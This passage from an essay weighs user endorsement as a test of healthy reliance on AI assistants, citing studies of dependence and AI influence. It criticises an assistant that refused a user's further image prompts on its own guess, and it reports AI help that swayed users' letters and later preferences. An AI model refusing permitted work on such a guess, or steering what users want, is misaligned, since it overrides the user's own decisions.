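Anthropic's test gives sensible answers in many cases where a measure in bits does not. It lets an AI fill in the nurse's tax return, and the man with the powered knee need not practise on crutches. An AI that maximised independent power would instead teach her to do her own taxes and him to walk on crutches. The test also rules out some actions that would score well on a measure of total power, such as doing a student's exercises when she is trying to learn.

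But the test concerns what a person *would* endorse, which she may never have said. On Pettit's account, an assistant that acts on what she would want if she were wiser gives her no control. The assistant that refused one more image prompt may have been right that its user was procrastinating, and the user might have agreed after a night's sleep. It still replaced the user's decision with its own guess about what the user would think on reflection. Anthropic partly guards against this by telling Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and to avoid paternalism.

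Dependence can distort a person's answer in several ways when she is asked whether she endorses her reliance on an AI, although asking her seems safer than guessing. For example, she may not know what she has lost. The students in Turkey who did worse after using an AI did not think they had learned less. Anyone making the same mistake would endorse her reliance for a false reason.

The ten-year user's answer also depends on when someone asks her. Her independent power has fallen from 3 bits to 2, so if someone asks today whether she wants to keep her assistant, she is comparing 6 bits with 2 and will surely say yes. That doesn't mean she endorses how she came to rely on it. Nobody offered her the option of a little practice along the way, which might have given her the same 6 bits while preserving all 3 of her own.

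An AI's help can change what the user endorses. In Yang's experiment, 34 of the 45 people who sent the switched letter said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment. They may have read the letter and agreed with it, or they may have adjusted their wishes to fit what they had already done. Yang asked only after they had sent it, so nobody can tell which. Among the sixty people whose AI complied, 26 preferred suspension afterwards. Only seven of the sixty had sent nothing, so at least 19 had sent a cancellation that they no longer wanted.

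The distortion is worst when a person reflects with the assistant's help. Some users in Sharma and colleagues' study told Claude that it knew better than they did, and asked it whether their partners loved them. If such a person wonders whether she relies on Claude too much, she will probably ask Claude. A reassuring answer would settle the question for her, and her endorsement of that reliance would mostly repeat Claude's opinion.

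Given these problems, it seems better to ask her early, while she still has her old skills, and again after she has spent time without the assistant. If the stakes are high, someone other than the assistant should ask. Even an informed and sincere yes covers only her own interests. Thousands of programmers, for example, could each endorse asking an AI in private and still regret the decline of the public forum.

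People can also set limits in advance. One programmer whose report Yang collected wanted to learn a project's architecture and told an assistant at the outset not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete piece anyway, the assistant refused because of the earlier rule, and the programmer was delighted. This closely resembles the refusal to write another image prompt, except that here the user had made the rule. It remains the user's rule only as long as the user can cancel it. If the programmer had mentioned a deadline, the assistant should have written the code.

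When it isn't clear whether someone has changed her mind or her resolve has weakened, the assistant can ask. But even a polite question can affect what people do. In Yang's experiment, asking permission to give an opinion reduced the share of people who sent their letter from 88% to 61%. Checking every request against the user's better judgement would also soon annoy her, so it makes sense for the assistant to ask only about skills she has said she wants to keep and decisions that are hard to undo.
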